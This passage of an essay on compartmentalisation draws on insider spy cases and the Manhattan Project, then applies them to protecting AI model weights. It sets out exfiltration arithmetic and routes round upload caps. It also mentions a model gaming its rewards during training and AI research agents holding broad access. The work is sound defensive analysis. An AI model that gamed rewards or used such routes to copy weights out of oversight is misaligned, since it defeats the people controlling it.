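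After returning to Washington in 1989, Ames tried to get back to the most sensitive cases. He volunteered to set up a group to review all of the CIA's Soviet cases and said he wanted to become deputy chief in Moscow, but he got neither job. His managers instead put him in charge of a branch that exposed him to most Soviet and East European operations in Western Europe. They then assigned him to a promotion panel whose members saw the personnel records of every operations officer of one grade. In 1990 he moved to the Counterintelligence Center, even though some managers there knew of suspicions about him. The CIA Inspector General found that, after one expansion of his access, Ames logged on to a computer and was surprised to see information about double agents, for which he had no established need-to-know.

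In December 1991, the CIA finally took the suspicions about Ames into account when assigning him a job, and put him in its Counternarcotics Center. The next year he wrote to the KGB, "My lack of access frustrates me". He also had to leave papers at hidden drop sites, which held less than he had delivered in person in Rome.

In the autumn of 1993, a change in the CIA's computer system gave Ames access to many more cables, on machines that could copy files to floppy disks. He told investigators that his earlier office computers had been little more than electric typewriters. The CIA Inspector General concluded that the disks let him carry out far more material at less risk. The FBI arrested him before he could deliver this material.

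### Hanssen: from the file room to the search box

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 to 2001. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he spent hours reading about Soviet espionage in a closed file room before his first contact with the Soviets. He was working on a criminal squad in New York at the time, but nobody restricted or monitored his access to the room, and he identified some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources there.

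Hanssen then held several jobs that spanned compartments. He managed the New York office's counterintelligence database. In the Budget Unit at headquarters, he helped justify the FBI's spending to Congress, which required sensitive information from every part of the Intelligence Division. In the Soviet Analytical Unit, he learned about the most sensitive human sources and technical operations against the Soviet Union. He told investigators that he found a second posting there "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it offered.

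Hanssen also relied on his colleagues being too polite to challenge him. The Webster Commission's *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) describes how he walked into classified meetings uninvited, picked up information at lunch, and went back to units he had left and logged on to their stand-alone computers. The access list did not protect one volume of special access material, about a programme for responding to a nuclear attack, because the volume was somewhere he could pick it up. He borrowed it from headquarters, photographed it in the back seat of his car and returned it.

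By 1999, Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, a job that took him a few hours a day. The FBI had given him a desktop computer connected to its Automated Case Support system (ACS), which held files on all of its investigations. *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser, Assistant Director, Security* states that Hanssen's legitimate permissions let him explore ACS without hacking it.

ACS had compartments of a kind, since staff could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the field office that had opened it. For some types of case, a search by someone without access would not reveal that the case existed, but it would send the agent in charge an alert called a "silent hit". The Webster Commission judged that these restrictions appeared to work when staff used them properly.

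Hanssen found several ways around ACS's access restrictions. As a headquarters supervisor, he could open cases that ACS normally restricted to a field office. About 500 of the documents he read should have had tighter restrictions, but many employees didn't understand the settings or know they existed. Staff also attached the same document to more than one file, so a report restricted in the case file could be open in an administrative file. When they did restrict a document, they often described it in a field that everyone could read, and Hanssen found these descriptions "very revealing".

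He could learn a lot from small traces. In one espionage case, he worked out who the suspect was, saw that the FBI had removed surveillance devices from the suspect's home, and noticed that nobody was adding new documents. He concluded that the FBI had closed the case and might start looking elsewhere, possibly at him. A lab's project names, calendars and computing budgets could be just as revealing, even if its research documents were restricted.

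In the spring of 1999, Hanssen came across documents in ACS from the FBI's most important search for a Russian spy. Some staff had uploaded them by mistake. The spy was Hanssen himself, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, and within a day Hanssen had that officer's true name. Finding a misplaced paper file in a room full of cabinets would have taken him far longer.

Hanssen also searched repeatedly for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. ACS logged these searches, but the FBI reviewed such logs only after someone made an allegation. After his arrest, the FBI used them to identify thousands of files he had opened. In all, he gave Moscow about 6,000 pages and 26 diskettes, and he contributed to the execution of at least three sources.

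The FBI was slow to fix the problem. In 2003, every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still open all of the Counterintelligence Division's cases, whatever their unit, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) reported that auditors later found that system security had improved but some measures were still incomplete or lacking.

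### Manning: a network shared across agencies

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad from late 2009 until her arrest in May 2010. She had a top secret clearance with access to SCI, and she used SIPRNet, the military's network for information up to the secret level, for her work. At her court-martial in 2013, she admitted giving WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables, hundreds of thousands of military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and assessments of Guantánamo Bay detainees. The court convicted her of espionage and theft but acquitted her of aiding the enemy.

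Manning's job was to analyse threats in part of Baghdad. One of the first documents she leaked was a cable from the US embassy in Iceland about a banking dispute, which she did not need for that work. But SIPRNet did not limit users to subjects relevant to their jobs. The State Department had put its cables in a database on the network so that other agencies could find them, as part of the post-September 11 drive to share intelligence. Manning collected them with wget, a free program that downloads files automatically, and carried data out on a rewritable disc.

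The State Department kept its most restricted cables out of the shared database, including those limited to named recipients. None of the leaked cables was above secret, about 6% were secret, and roughly half were unclassified. The restricted cables seem to have been protected because they weren't on the network. But Manning could also use a top secret network and leaked little or nothing from it, so her choice partly explains the absence of top secret documents.

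A Pentagon task force reviewed the leaked military files and found less strategic damage than officials had feared, although it saw a risk to Afghans who had helped American forces. After the leak, the Pentagon blocked most SIPRNet computers from writing to removable media. In 2011, officials told the Senate that about 12% of the computers could still write to it for operational reasons. The State Department disconnected its cable database from SIPRNet.

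### Snowden: an administrator who could read what he maintained

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii from 2012, first through the contractor Dell and then through Booz Allen Hamilton. At Dell he was a systems administrator. Administrators move files, make backups and repair accounts, and the rights they need for this often let them read the files too. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 report says he began mass copying in the summer of 2012, used automated tools to collect documents, and searched his colleagues' personal network drives. He flew to Hong Kong in May 2013 and gave documents to journalists.

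The committee put the total at more than 1.5 million documents. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that he had taken far fewer than officials claimed, and that investigators had failed to separate the files he copied from those he had only touched. The journalist Barton Gellman, who received documents from him, published a list of errors in the committee's summary, mostly about Snowden's life and career. The committee also wrote that Snowden had tricked colleagues into giving him their credentials, which he denies. Nobody seriously disputes that an administrator could copy large numbers of documents unrelated to his own work without anyone stopping him.

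Even so, Snowden's administrator rights did not give him access to everything he wanted. He told the *South China Morning Post* that he took the Booz Allen job because it gave him access to lists of computers the NSA had hacked, which suggests that a boundary had kept those lists from him until he changed jobs. The *Guardian* also reported in 2013 that his documents described companies helping the NSA to weaken encryption but did not name them, because the names had still tighter protection.

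Afterwards, the NSA announced that it would require two people for certain administrative tasks and cut the number of administrators by about 90%. In 2016, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully carried out several of its new controls on privileged users.

### Two tests of the later reforms

Manning's leak prompted a 2011 executive order that required agencies with classified networks to set up insider-threat programmes. Two later leaks show that the agencies applied the lessons from Manning's case unevenly.

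In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing CIA hacking tools and manuals under the name Vault 7. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former developer in the unit that made the tools, over the leak. The CIA had removed some of his administrator rights in April 2016, after a dispute with colleagues. Prosecutors showed that he restored his old access by rolling a server back to a saved state from before the change, and then copied backup files. Afterward he undid the rollback and deleted logs. Revoking someone's access therefore isn't enough if an old copy of the system still grants it.

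A CIA task force investigated the loss in 2017, and Senator Ron Wyden released part of its report in 2020. The task force found that the unit had not compartmented most of its sensitive cyber weapons, that users shared administrator passwords, and that old data stayed available to them indefinitely. Because user activity on that network was not monitored, the task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It also said that if a foreign state had received the files and not published them, the CIA might still not know about the theft.

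One folder, which contained the final versions of the tools and their source code, was better protected. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. This is some evidence that a boundary can help inside an otherwise open network, although the thief already had a great deal of source code from elsewhere.

Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. His clearance let him use a top secret network. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information on Discord, a chat service. Some pages he posted had compartment markings for human sources and intercepted communications.

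The Air Force Inspector General's 2023 report found that the unit's leaders had made need-to-know unclear by encouraging technical staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. This gave the staff more classified information than they needed and made it harder to question someone who was reading it. Supervisors saw Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and told him to stop, and later caught him looking at unrelated material again. Some colleagues knew more than they reported. After a decade of insider-threat reforms at the agencies, his unit still relied on colleagues to report him as the final check.

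### Jobs that cross compartments

| Insider | Years active | Access from the job | Route to more | What apparently stayed out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–94 | CIA operations involving Soviet intelligence officers | Later posts, other offices, loosely limited computer access | Many new Soviet cases after January 1986 |
| Hanssen | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | Broad FBI counterintelligence files | Open file room, then a searchable case system | Many sources of the New York office |
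| Manning | 2009–10 | Secret-level military network | Bulk copying from a database shared across agencies | The State Department's most restricted cables |
| Snowden | 2012–13 | Administrator rights at the NSA | Automated copying, colleagues' drives, a new job | Names of companies that helped weaken encryption |
| Schulte | 2016 | CIA development network | An old server state that restored his rights | Probably the folder of finished tools |
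| Teixeira | 2022–23 | Top secret network he helped maintain | Searches and briefings outside his work | Not public |

Ames and Hanssen reviewed information from many operations, while Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira looked after computer systems. Manning was an ordinary analyst, but used a network that gave such analysts access to many agencies' files. An organisation needs people to do this work, but it can decide how many of them have access across compartments and whether each needs every file all the time. AI research agents may come to hold a similar position at a lab.

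A few such jobs can account for much of the risk. Imagine an agency with 20 compartments of equal value and 1,000 employees, of whom 980 can read one compartment each and 20 can read them all. If every employee is equally likely to become a spy, the average spy can read

(980 × 1 + 20 × 20) / 1,000 = 1.38 compartments

The 20 people with full access are 2% of the staff but account for 29% of this total. If each of them is ten times as likely as anyone else to be the spy, because spies seek out these jobs and foreign services try to recruit the people in them, the average rises to 4.2 compartments. Halving the number of people with full access lowers it to 2.7. Hanssen's pleasure at returning to the Soviet Analytical Unit and Ames's repeated requests for broader work suggest that the second assumption is closer to the truth.

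When files were on paper, even people with broad access could carry away only so much. At a page each, the 250,000 cables Manning copied would have weighed more than a tonne, and the documents the committee attributed to Snowden nearly seven. Ames needed bags to carry a few hundred sheets. A spy using paper files also had to know which cabinet to open, but Hanssen could search a computer by keyword. The computers recorded each search, which could have made him easier to catch than in an unmonitored file room.

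### Would the damage have been greater without compartments?

Defenders of compartments can reply that these insiders would have taken even more from an organisation without them. The best evidence comes from the FBI. Before the bureau introduced its case-management system, ACS, in 1995, the New York office tested it by giving an MIT intern an ordinary user's access. The intern opened a number of restricted files in an afternoon. After that, New York's intelligence agents generally refused to upload certain national security information, against FBI policy.

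The Washington office had uploaded some of its sensitive information to ACS. The Webster Commission reported that the office's Russian intelligence units were apparently hard hit by Hanssen's later searches and lost many sources. In New York, only two human sources were in jeopardy. Information about both had got into ACS because New York sent paper documents to other offices, which uploaded them.

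This comparison involves the same spy, the same computer system and two groups doing similar work, but it is imperfect because the commission did not publish how many sources each office had, and Hanssen knew Washington's programmes well enough to search for them precisely. Still, the way New York's two sources were exposed supports the view that keeping files out of ACS protected the rest. It also shows how a compartment fails when its members send material to people who follow different rules.

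Evidence from the CIA is weaker, though far more was at stake there. The survival of new cases after January 1986 fits the reply, but Ames had changed jobs by then. The task force that began investigating the losses later that year could have checked whether fewer people had known about the surviving cases than about the lost ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted that the task force made no comprehensive analysis of the cases that had not been compromised.

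One agency's compartments also could not protect a secret that another agency held. In June 1985, Ames identified Valeriy Martynov and Sergey Motorin, KGB officers who were spying for the FBI, and Hanssen identified them again that October. Perfect compartments at either agency would not have saved them, because the other agency's spy also knew their names. A lab that shares a method with a partner or a cloud provider has the same problem.

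The selection of cases probably makes compartments look worse than they are. The Webster Commission cited a count of 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999. Congress and inspectors general write long reports about the few who did the most damage, and those few tend to have had unusually broad access. A clerk who sells the contents of one compartment gets much less attention. Spies who were never caught could bias the picture in the other direction, but nobody can count them.

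Access lists also help investigators find the spy afterwards. In 1991, when the CIA and FBI jointly reopened the search for the source of the 1985 losses, they identified 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for closer attention. The FBI had tried to do the same for Martynov and Motorin in the 1980s, but its records were so poor, and its staff had ignored need-to-know so often, that it could not establish who had known about the two men. It therefore investigated none of the employees who had known, and in September 1987, the month after Hanssen returned to the Soviet Analytical Unit, it reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

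## What did compartments cost the atomic bomb project and the intelligence agencies?

Compartments keep information from spies, but also from colleagues who may need it. The best-known dispute about this drawback comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Its military commander thought compartments sped up the work, while some of its scientists thought compartments had delayed the bomb by more than a year.

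### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, called compartmentalization the heart of security in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*. His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their jobs and nothing else. He argued that this also made them more efficient by keeping them focused on their own work.

The rule went well beyond the laboratories. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history, the regulations put employees into small teams and barred each team from discussing the others' work. The Army divided up blueprints so that nobody could tell from one part what the whole plant was for. It also told suppliers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place.

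Written agreements limited what laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943, Groves negotiated one with Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, whose Chicago laboratory worked on the reactors that would make plutonium. It listed who could exchange information and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Anything the agreement didn't cover required permission from Groves or his district engineer.

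Groves told everyone on the project to telephone him directly if they thought something would delay the bomb by even a day. But this only helped with delays that somebody could see. A scientist who lacks a fact from another laboratory usually doesn't know that the fact exists, so he can't report that lacking it is slowing him down.

### The exception at Los Alamos

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to allow much more discussion inside Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the rules he had set by June 1943 let staff read any document that would help them work more effectively or protect secrets more easily, and did not regulate conversation. The laboratory also held a colloquium on its technical problems, which soon became weekly.

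Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, even though Los Alamos needed this information. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes Oppenheimer's rules as an attempt at a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling" compartments.

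Los Alamos was in effect one large compartment. The Army fenced in the whole community, censored its mail and, until autumn 1944, let residents leave the area only in emergencies.

### Did compartments delay the bomb by eighteen months?

Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said compartments had kept scientists from realising they could produce enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium used in the Hiroshima bomb. The facts that would have shown this were in different compartments.

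The timing weakens this as a charge against Groves. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was practical, and American officials accepted this that autumn, about a year before Groves took over. If this is the delay Szilard meant, it happened under the earlier civilian committee, which had required strict compartments since 1940. Saving eighteen months would also have required starting an enormous building programme before the United States entered the war, and better-informed scientists might not have persuaded the government to pay for it.

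The eighteen-month figure is Szilard's own estimate, and he was far from neutral. According to the Department of Energy, Groves had him watched and refused to stop in 1943 despite what Groves called the "barrenness of the results".

Milder complaints from people closer to Groves are better evidence that the rules caused problems. In December 1942, Compton suggested exempting more senior people from the compartments. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer found the contacts between laboratories inadequate. None of them said how much time was lost because of the rules.

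The project also lost people because of the policy. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the secrecy depressed him and he would be more useful at his old employer, Westinghouse. Groves had originally wanted to make the scientists military officers. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, two physicists Oppenheimer was trying to recruit, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected that a military environment was bad for research. Groves had to promise the laboratory would stay civilian at first.

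The historian Stanley Goldberg took a more favourable view of Groves. According to Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*, Goldberg considered him a genius at organisation. Groves divided an immense job into manageable pieces and put them back together, producing a bomb in less than three years. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, stressed that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components.

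This helps explain why Groves and the scientists could both be right about what they saw. The project employed 160,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running plants, and someone who watches a dial may work just as well without knowing what it measures. A physicist with an unsolved problem is more likely to need something from another laboratory. But the project's success doesn't show that its compartments did little harm, because there was no similar project without them to compare it with.

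Szilard also said that compartments did not keep secrets very well, because important matters gradually leaked through. This is consistent with his claim about the delay, since information that leaks too slowly to help a project in a hurry can still leak fast enough for a patient spy.

### What Fuchs and Hall could take

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, both gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security force listened to telephone calls and read mail but caught none of the spies at Los Alamos.

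Tighter compartments would probably not have protected implosion, the most valuable secret that Fuchs and Hall passed on. In implosion, explosives squeeze a plutonium core to set off a nuclear explosion. Fuchs worked on the theory and Hall on experiments to test it, so both needed to know about it. Fuchs also passed on information about the hydrogen bomb, and stricter rules might have kept some of that from him for a while.

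However, stricter rules could have made the stolen material harder to verify. The Soviets did not entirely trust what their spies sent, and the Department of Energy says Hall's information was an important supplement to Fuchs's and helped confirm it. If Hall had known only about his own measurements, Moscow would have had less to check Fuchs's reports against. Sharing a secret with more people gives a foreign service more potential spies and can also help it tell good information from bad.

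A third spy, David Greenglass, was an Army sergeant who worked as a machinist. Technicians were barred from the colloquium, but he still sketched parts he saw in the workshop. His sketches were crude compared with what Fuchs could supply. By April 1944, a Soviet agent had also obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Chicago laboratory, which was compartmented. The National Counterintelligence Center still judged the spying at Los Alamos the most successful of the war, based on how useful the information was.

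Closing off the groups at Los Alamos from one another could have delayed the atomic bomb when its design had to change in the summer of 1944. The laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another, as in a gun, but found that plutonium from reactors would go off too early. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, which required explosives experts, mathematicians and nuclear physicists to work together. If these groups had known nothing of each other's work, they would first have had to catch up. The first test came about eleven months after the reorganisation, so even a two-month delay would have made that period almost a fifth longer.

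The time the Soviets saved is harder to estimate. Wellerstein notes that they repeated all of the work independently, and that most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. In his account, generals like Groves would argue that secrecy only had to delay the Soviet bomb and make it more expensive, not prevent it forever.

By that standard, compartments increase a country's lead if they delay its rival by more than they delay its own work. If Szilard's estimate were right, compartments would have had to delay the Soviets by more than eighteen months. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. But Groves's main concern during the war was Germany, and his investigators found no evidence of German or Japanese spying on the project. Keeping the project's existence secret may have helped prevent such spying, but that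 doesn't show that the barriers between American scientists were necessary.

### Secret patents and later inventions

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses wartime patent secrecy orders to study more systematically how secrecy affected later inventions. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret, and it withheld their patents while the order lasted. It issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 patent applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. It cancelled almost all of them on November 30, 1945.

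Officials tended to choose the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with open ones would be misleading. Gross instead compared patents that had stayed secret for longer and shorter periods. Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 took about two and a half years longer to become patents than open ones of the same type and year, while those from 1945 took hardly any longer. He also compared secret patents with some 13,000 that officials had considered for secrecy but left open.

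Among inventors without wartime research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret invention from 1945 than one from 1940, after adjusting for differences between years and types of technology. Patents that officials had considered keeping secret but left open showed no such pattern. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the invention and later faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up work but didn't make inventors permanently forget the ideas. Because the Patent Office only began printing citations in 1947, Gross also tracked new technical words in patent titles and found a similar pattern.

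Gross studied commercial use by searching the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. Customers may have bought similar products elsewhere, so their loss could have been smaller than Du Pont's.

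Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. This was mainly true of small firms and firms without government research contracts. But the inventions did seem to stay secret under the policy, since new terms from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books only after the orders ended.

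Gross found no detectable effect of secrecy on later citations for inventors who had wartime research contracts. These inventors could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers. This may mean that secrecy does less harm when there is a practical way to admit the people who need to know. But contractors also had the government as a customer and may have differed from other firms in other ways.

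The study leaves out the Manhattan Project's patents, so it can't test Szilard's claim. It also measures secrecy between companies, whereas compartments inside an AI lab would separate colleagues at the same company. The delay in follow-up work is relevant to a lab, because its researchers also build on each other's results. The finding that companies abandoned whole fields is less relevant, because a lab can still profit from research that it hides from some of its staff.

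### From need-to-know to need-to-share

Intelligence analysts face a problem like Szilard's, because a clue held by one agency may mean little until someone compares it with a clue held by another. The 9/11 Commission described several ways this comparison failed to happen. In January 2000, the NSA had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the September 11 hijackers, but had not distributed it, and nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies sent information only through a compartmented channel, or could not share it when someone asked.

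The Commission argued that need-to-know works only if people can predict who will need a piece of information. It noted that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It called for a culture of "need-to-share" with safeguards. Agencies would separate what they had learned from how they had learned it, and circulate the first part widely. Analysts could ask for more detail, and the system would apply access rules to each request and record who had made it.

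In 2004, Congress passed a reform law that created a director of national intelligence, established the National Counterterrorism Center and required agencies to share information on terrorism more effectively, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Hindsight makes the case for sharing look stronger than it is. Investigators knew afterward which clues mattered, but an analyst in 2001 would have seen them among thousands of others. In December 2009, a man tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, and a White House review found that much of the relevant intelligence had been widely available to analysts, but they had not connected it. Analysts who have access to the clues still need the time and skill to connect them.

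Manning's leak in 2010 showed the risk of wider sharing. The Commission's safeguards were supposed to prevent bulk downloads like hers by controlling access to the data itself. The government then partly reversed course by restricting the routes she had used, but in October 2011 the president ordered agencies to improve both the sharing and the protection of classified information. The National Counterterrorism Center remained, and agencies did not return to the separate systems they had before 2001.

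### Which kinds of work suffered most?

Compartments seem to interfere most with combining findings, since Szilard, Gross and the Commission all found problems there. Suppose a lab has twelve projects, and a useful idea requires two findings, each equally likely to come from any project. Both will come from the same project only one time in twelve, so sealing off every project would block 92% of these ideas. Three compartments of four projects each would block 67%, but an intruder in one project could immediately read all four in that compartment. The lab would lose fewer ideas by grouping projects whose findings are often combined, as Los Alamos did with the different parts of bomb design.

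A manager who sees everything can make some of the missing connections, but not all. Groves knew that the Navy had its own method of enriching uranium with heat, but his advisers thought it was too weak to produce bomb material on its own. In spring 1944, Oppenheimer realised that it could do the first stage and feed the Army's main enrichment plants. Building a plant for this brought the uranium bomb forward by only about a week, according to later estimates, but an earlier start might have saved more time.

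Compartments also make errors harder to spot. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that staff at the Oak Ridge plant, unaware of the danger, had stored uranium in a way that could have started an accidental chain reaction. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount could be dangerous when dissolved in water. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the problem, and Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain it.

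Feynman also described a group of young technicians who ran calculations at Los Alamos without knowing what they were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, nine times the earlier rate, and began inventing better methods, including working on several problems at once. This is one man's story, told thirty years later, but it contradicts Groves's view that people work best when they know only their own task.

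There is less evidence about duplicated effort, partly because people who unknowingly repeat each other's work may never find out. The Manhattan Project also duplicated work on purpose, by building several kinds of uranium plant at once in case some failed.

Compartments can also hinder internal criticism. In July 1945, Szilard circulated a petition about the use of the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves's compartments worked against it, because many of the people who might have signed did not know what they were building.

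### How similar is commercial research?

The Manhattan Project had advantages that a company lacks. The government could pay for several solutions to the same problem, and the war gave scientists a strong reason to accept rules they disliked. Even so, Condon left after a month. Researchers at an AI company can leave for a competitor that gives them more freedom and take what they know with them.

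The project also had an unusually clear goal. Once its leaders knew what kind of bomb they wanted, they could divide much of the work among plants and suppliers. AI developers can do the same with some tasks, such as running a data centre, but it is harder to predict who will need an experiment's result when nobody knows what it will be. Most of a lab's research staff therefore resemble the scientists at Los Alamos more than the plant workers at Oak Ridge.

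Later improvements also matter more to an AI company than they did to Groves. He needed a working bomb as soon as possible and could accept losing ideas that would only have helped years later. An AI company builds each model on what it learned from previous ones, so a delay of the kind Gross found could affect several generations of models.

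## How many people and systems need access to the weights?

Secrecy did the most harm where people had to combine each other's findings. Restricting access to model weights does less harm of this kind, because hardly anyone learns anything by reading the weights directly. Researchers, testers and customers need the model's answers, and engineers need its training to run without faults. Programs can provide both without giving them the file. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of a model don't require free read access to its full weights.

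Very few people need to read the weights file, but thousands of machines do, because every server that runs the model holds all or part of it. Somebody also administers each of those servers.

### How big is the file?

A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, would fill a 2-terabyte file. During training, the standard method keeps 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes in total: the 2-byte working value, a 2-byte gradient that indicates how to adjust it, a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight, and two 4-byte running averages that smooth the adjustments.

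An intruder who only wants to run the model needs only the 2 terabytes of weights. He may need even less, because developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. The same model takes about 1 terabyte at 8 bits per weight and half a terabyte at 4 bits, often with little loss of quality. Under a given limit on outbound traffic, stealing the 4-bit copy takes a quarter as long as stealing the 16-bit original, so a lab should base its limits on the smallest copy worth stealing.

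| Stage | Size in the example | What one server holds | What people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 TB | A few percent of the weights | Progress measures and controls |
| Saved checkpoints | About 14 TB each | Storage systems hold complete sets | A way to restore one |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 TB, plus 1–2 TB for each copy that attempts tasks | A part, or a full compressed copy | Sample answers and scores |
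| Evaluation and internal use | 0.5–2 TB per copy | Often a full copy | Answers, sometimes internal signals |
| Public service and partner clouds | 0.5–1 TB per copy | Often a full copy | Answers |
| Outside testing | Usually nothing on the tester's machines | Nothing | Answers |

### Training and checkpoints

Suppose the lab trains the model on 16,384 chips, with eight in each server. In one common arrangement, each group of 256 chips splits one copy of the model, and the 64 groups train on different data. Each server holds about 3% of the weights, which is useless on its own.

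Splitting the weights across servers during training gives them only limited protection. The servers constantly exchange data, and any of them may have to reload the whole model after a failure. If they all run under one account, an intruder on one server can use that account to fetch the rest of the weights from storage. The lab therefore has to treat the entire training job, including the storage it reads from, as one compartment.

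That storage holds checkpoints, which are saved states of the training run. A checkpoint can leave out the gradients, so each one takes about 14 terabytes in the example. Saving one every six hours for 90 days would produce 360 of them, or about 5,000 terabytes.

A lab could delete most of its old checkpoints, but it has good reasons to keep some. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February, after the model began gaming its rewards. The rollback was possible only because the company still had an earlier checkpoint. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, so old checkpoints need the same protection as the final file. The programs that save and restore checkpoints need access to them, but nobody has to open one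 by hand.

### Reinforcement learning, evaluation and unreleased models

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Labs often run the attempts on separate servers, which need a new copy of the weights every time the model changes.

With 100 copies of 1 terabyte each, every refresh moves 100 terabytes across the internal network. A theft that sends a 101st copy to another machine adds only 1% to this traffic, so an alarm based on volume would probably miss it. Checking each destination against an approved list would work better. The attempts can also involve running code that the model wrote, and that code has to run somewhere that cannot reach the weights. Anthropic says it has typically run its training and evaluation workloads in sandboxes, which are closed test environments separate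 from its production systems, and that it uses its own models to look for weaknesses in them.

Most evaluations only require sending questions to the model. Research on how models work internally is harder to accommodate because it measures signals inside the model and sometimes alters weights to see what changes. A lab can run these experiments next to the weights and return only the measurements. But if researchers can run any code they like there, that code can also copy the weights into the results. The lab has to choose between letting many people run a narrow set of approved experiments and letting a few people run any code.

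Labs also have more sets of weights than products. Anthropic told Axios that it trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its staff heavily use one of these, Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than the strongest model Anthropic had offered to customers by then. A lab that reserves its strictest controls for released models could leave its most capable model exposed. But an unreleased model is easier to confine, because it doesn't need copies to serve millions of customers.

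### A full copy on every server

Serving the model to the public spreads complete copies of the weights much more widely than training does. At 8 bits per weight, the example model fits into one server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each. If the lab needs 1,000 such servers to meet demand, it has 1,000 complete copies, and an intruder would need to steal only one of them to have the whole model.

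The lab has an advantage because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose each server produces 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At about 4 bytes each, that is 40 kilobytes a second. If the lab caps each server's output at twice the normal rate, an intruder could use the spare half to send out a terabyte from one server in about 290 days.

If the intruder controls all 1,000 servers, though, he can have each send a different thousandth of the file, and the upload takes seven hours. He could get that control through the system that installs software on the servers. The lab therefore has to limit total uploads as well as uploads from each server, and protect any system that manages the servers.

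A lab also cannot safely protect a public model's weights less than a restricted model's if both use the same file. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. Fable 5 comes with broader classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights file would get Mythos 5 without those classifiers.

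### Copies in other companies' hands

Many of these servers belong to other companies. An appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds as well as Anthropic's own service. It also lists versions for national security work on Amazon's secret and top secret clouds.

Adding environments raises the risk even if each is as secure as the last. If an intruder has a 1% chance a month of reaching the weights in each environment, the chance over two years is 21% with one environment and 62% with four, assuming the risks are independent. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires partners to have equivalent controls, including logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs and approval for access, but a partner's technicians still need access to the machines to repair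 them.

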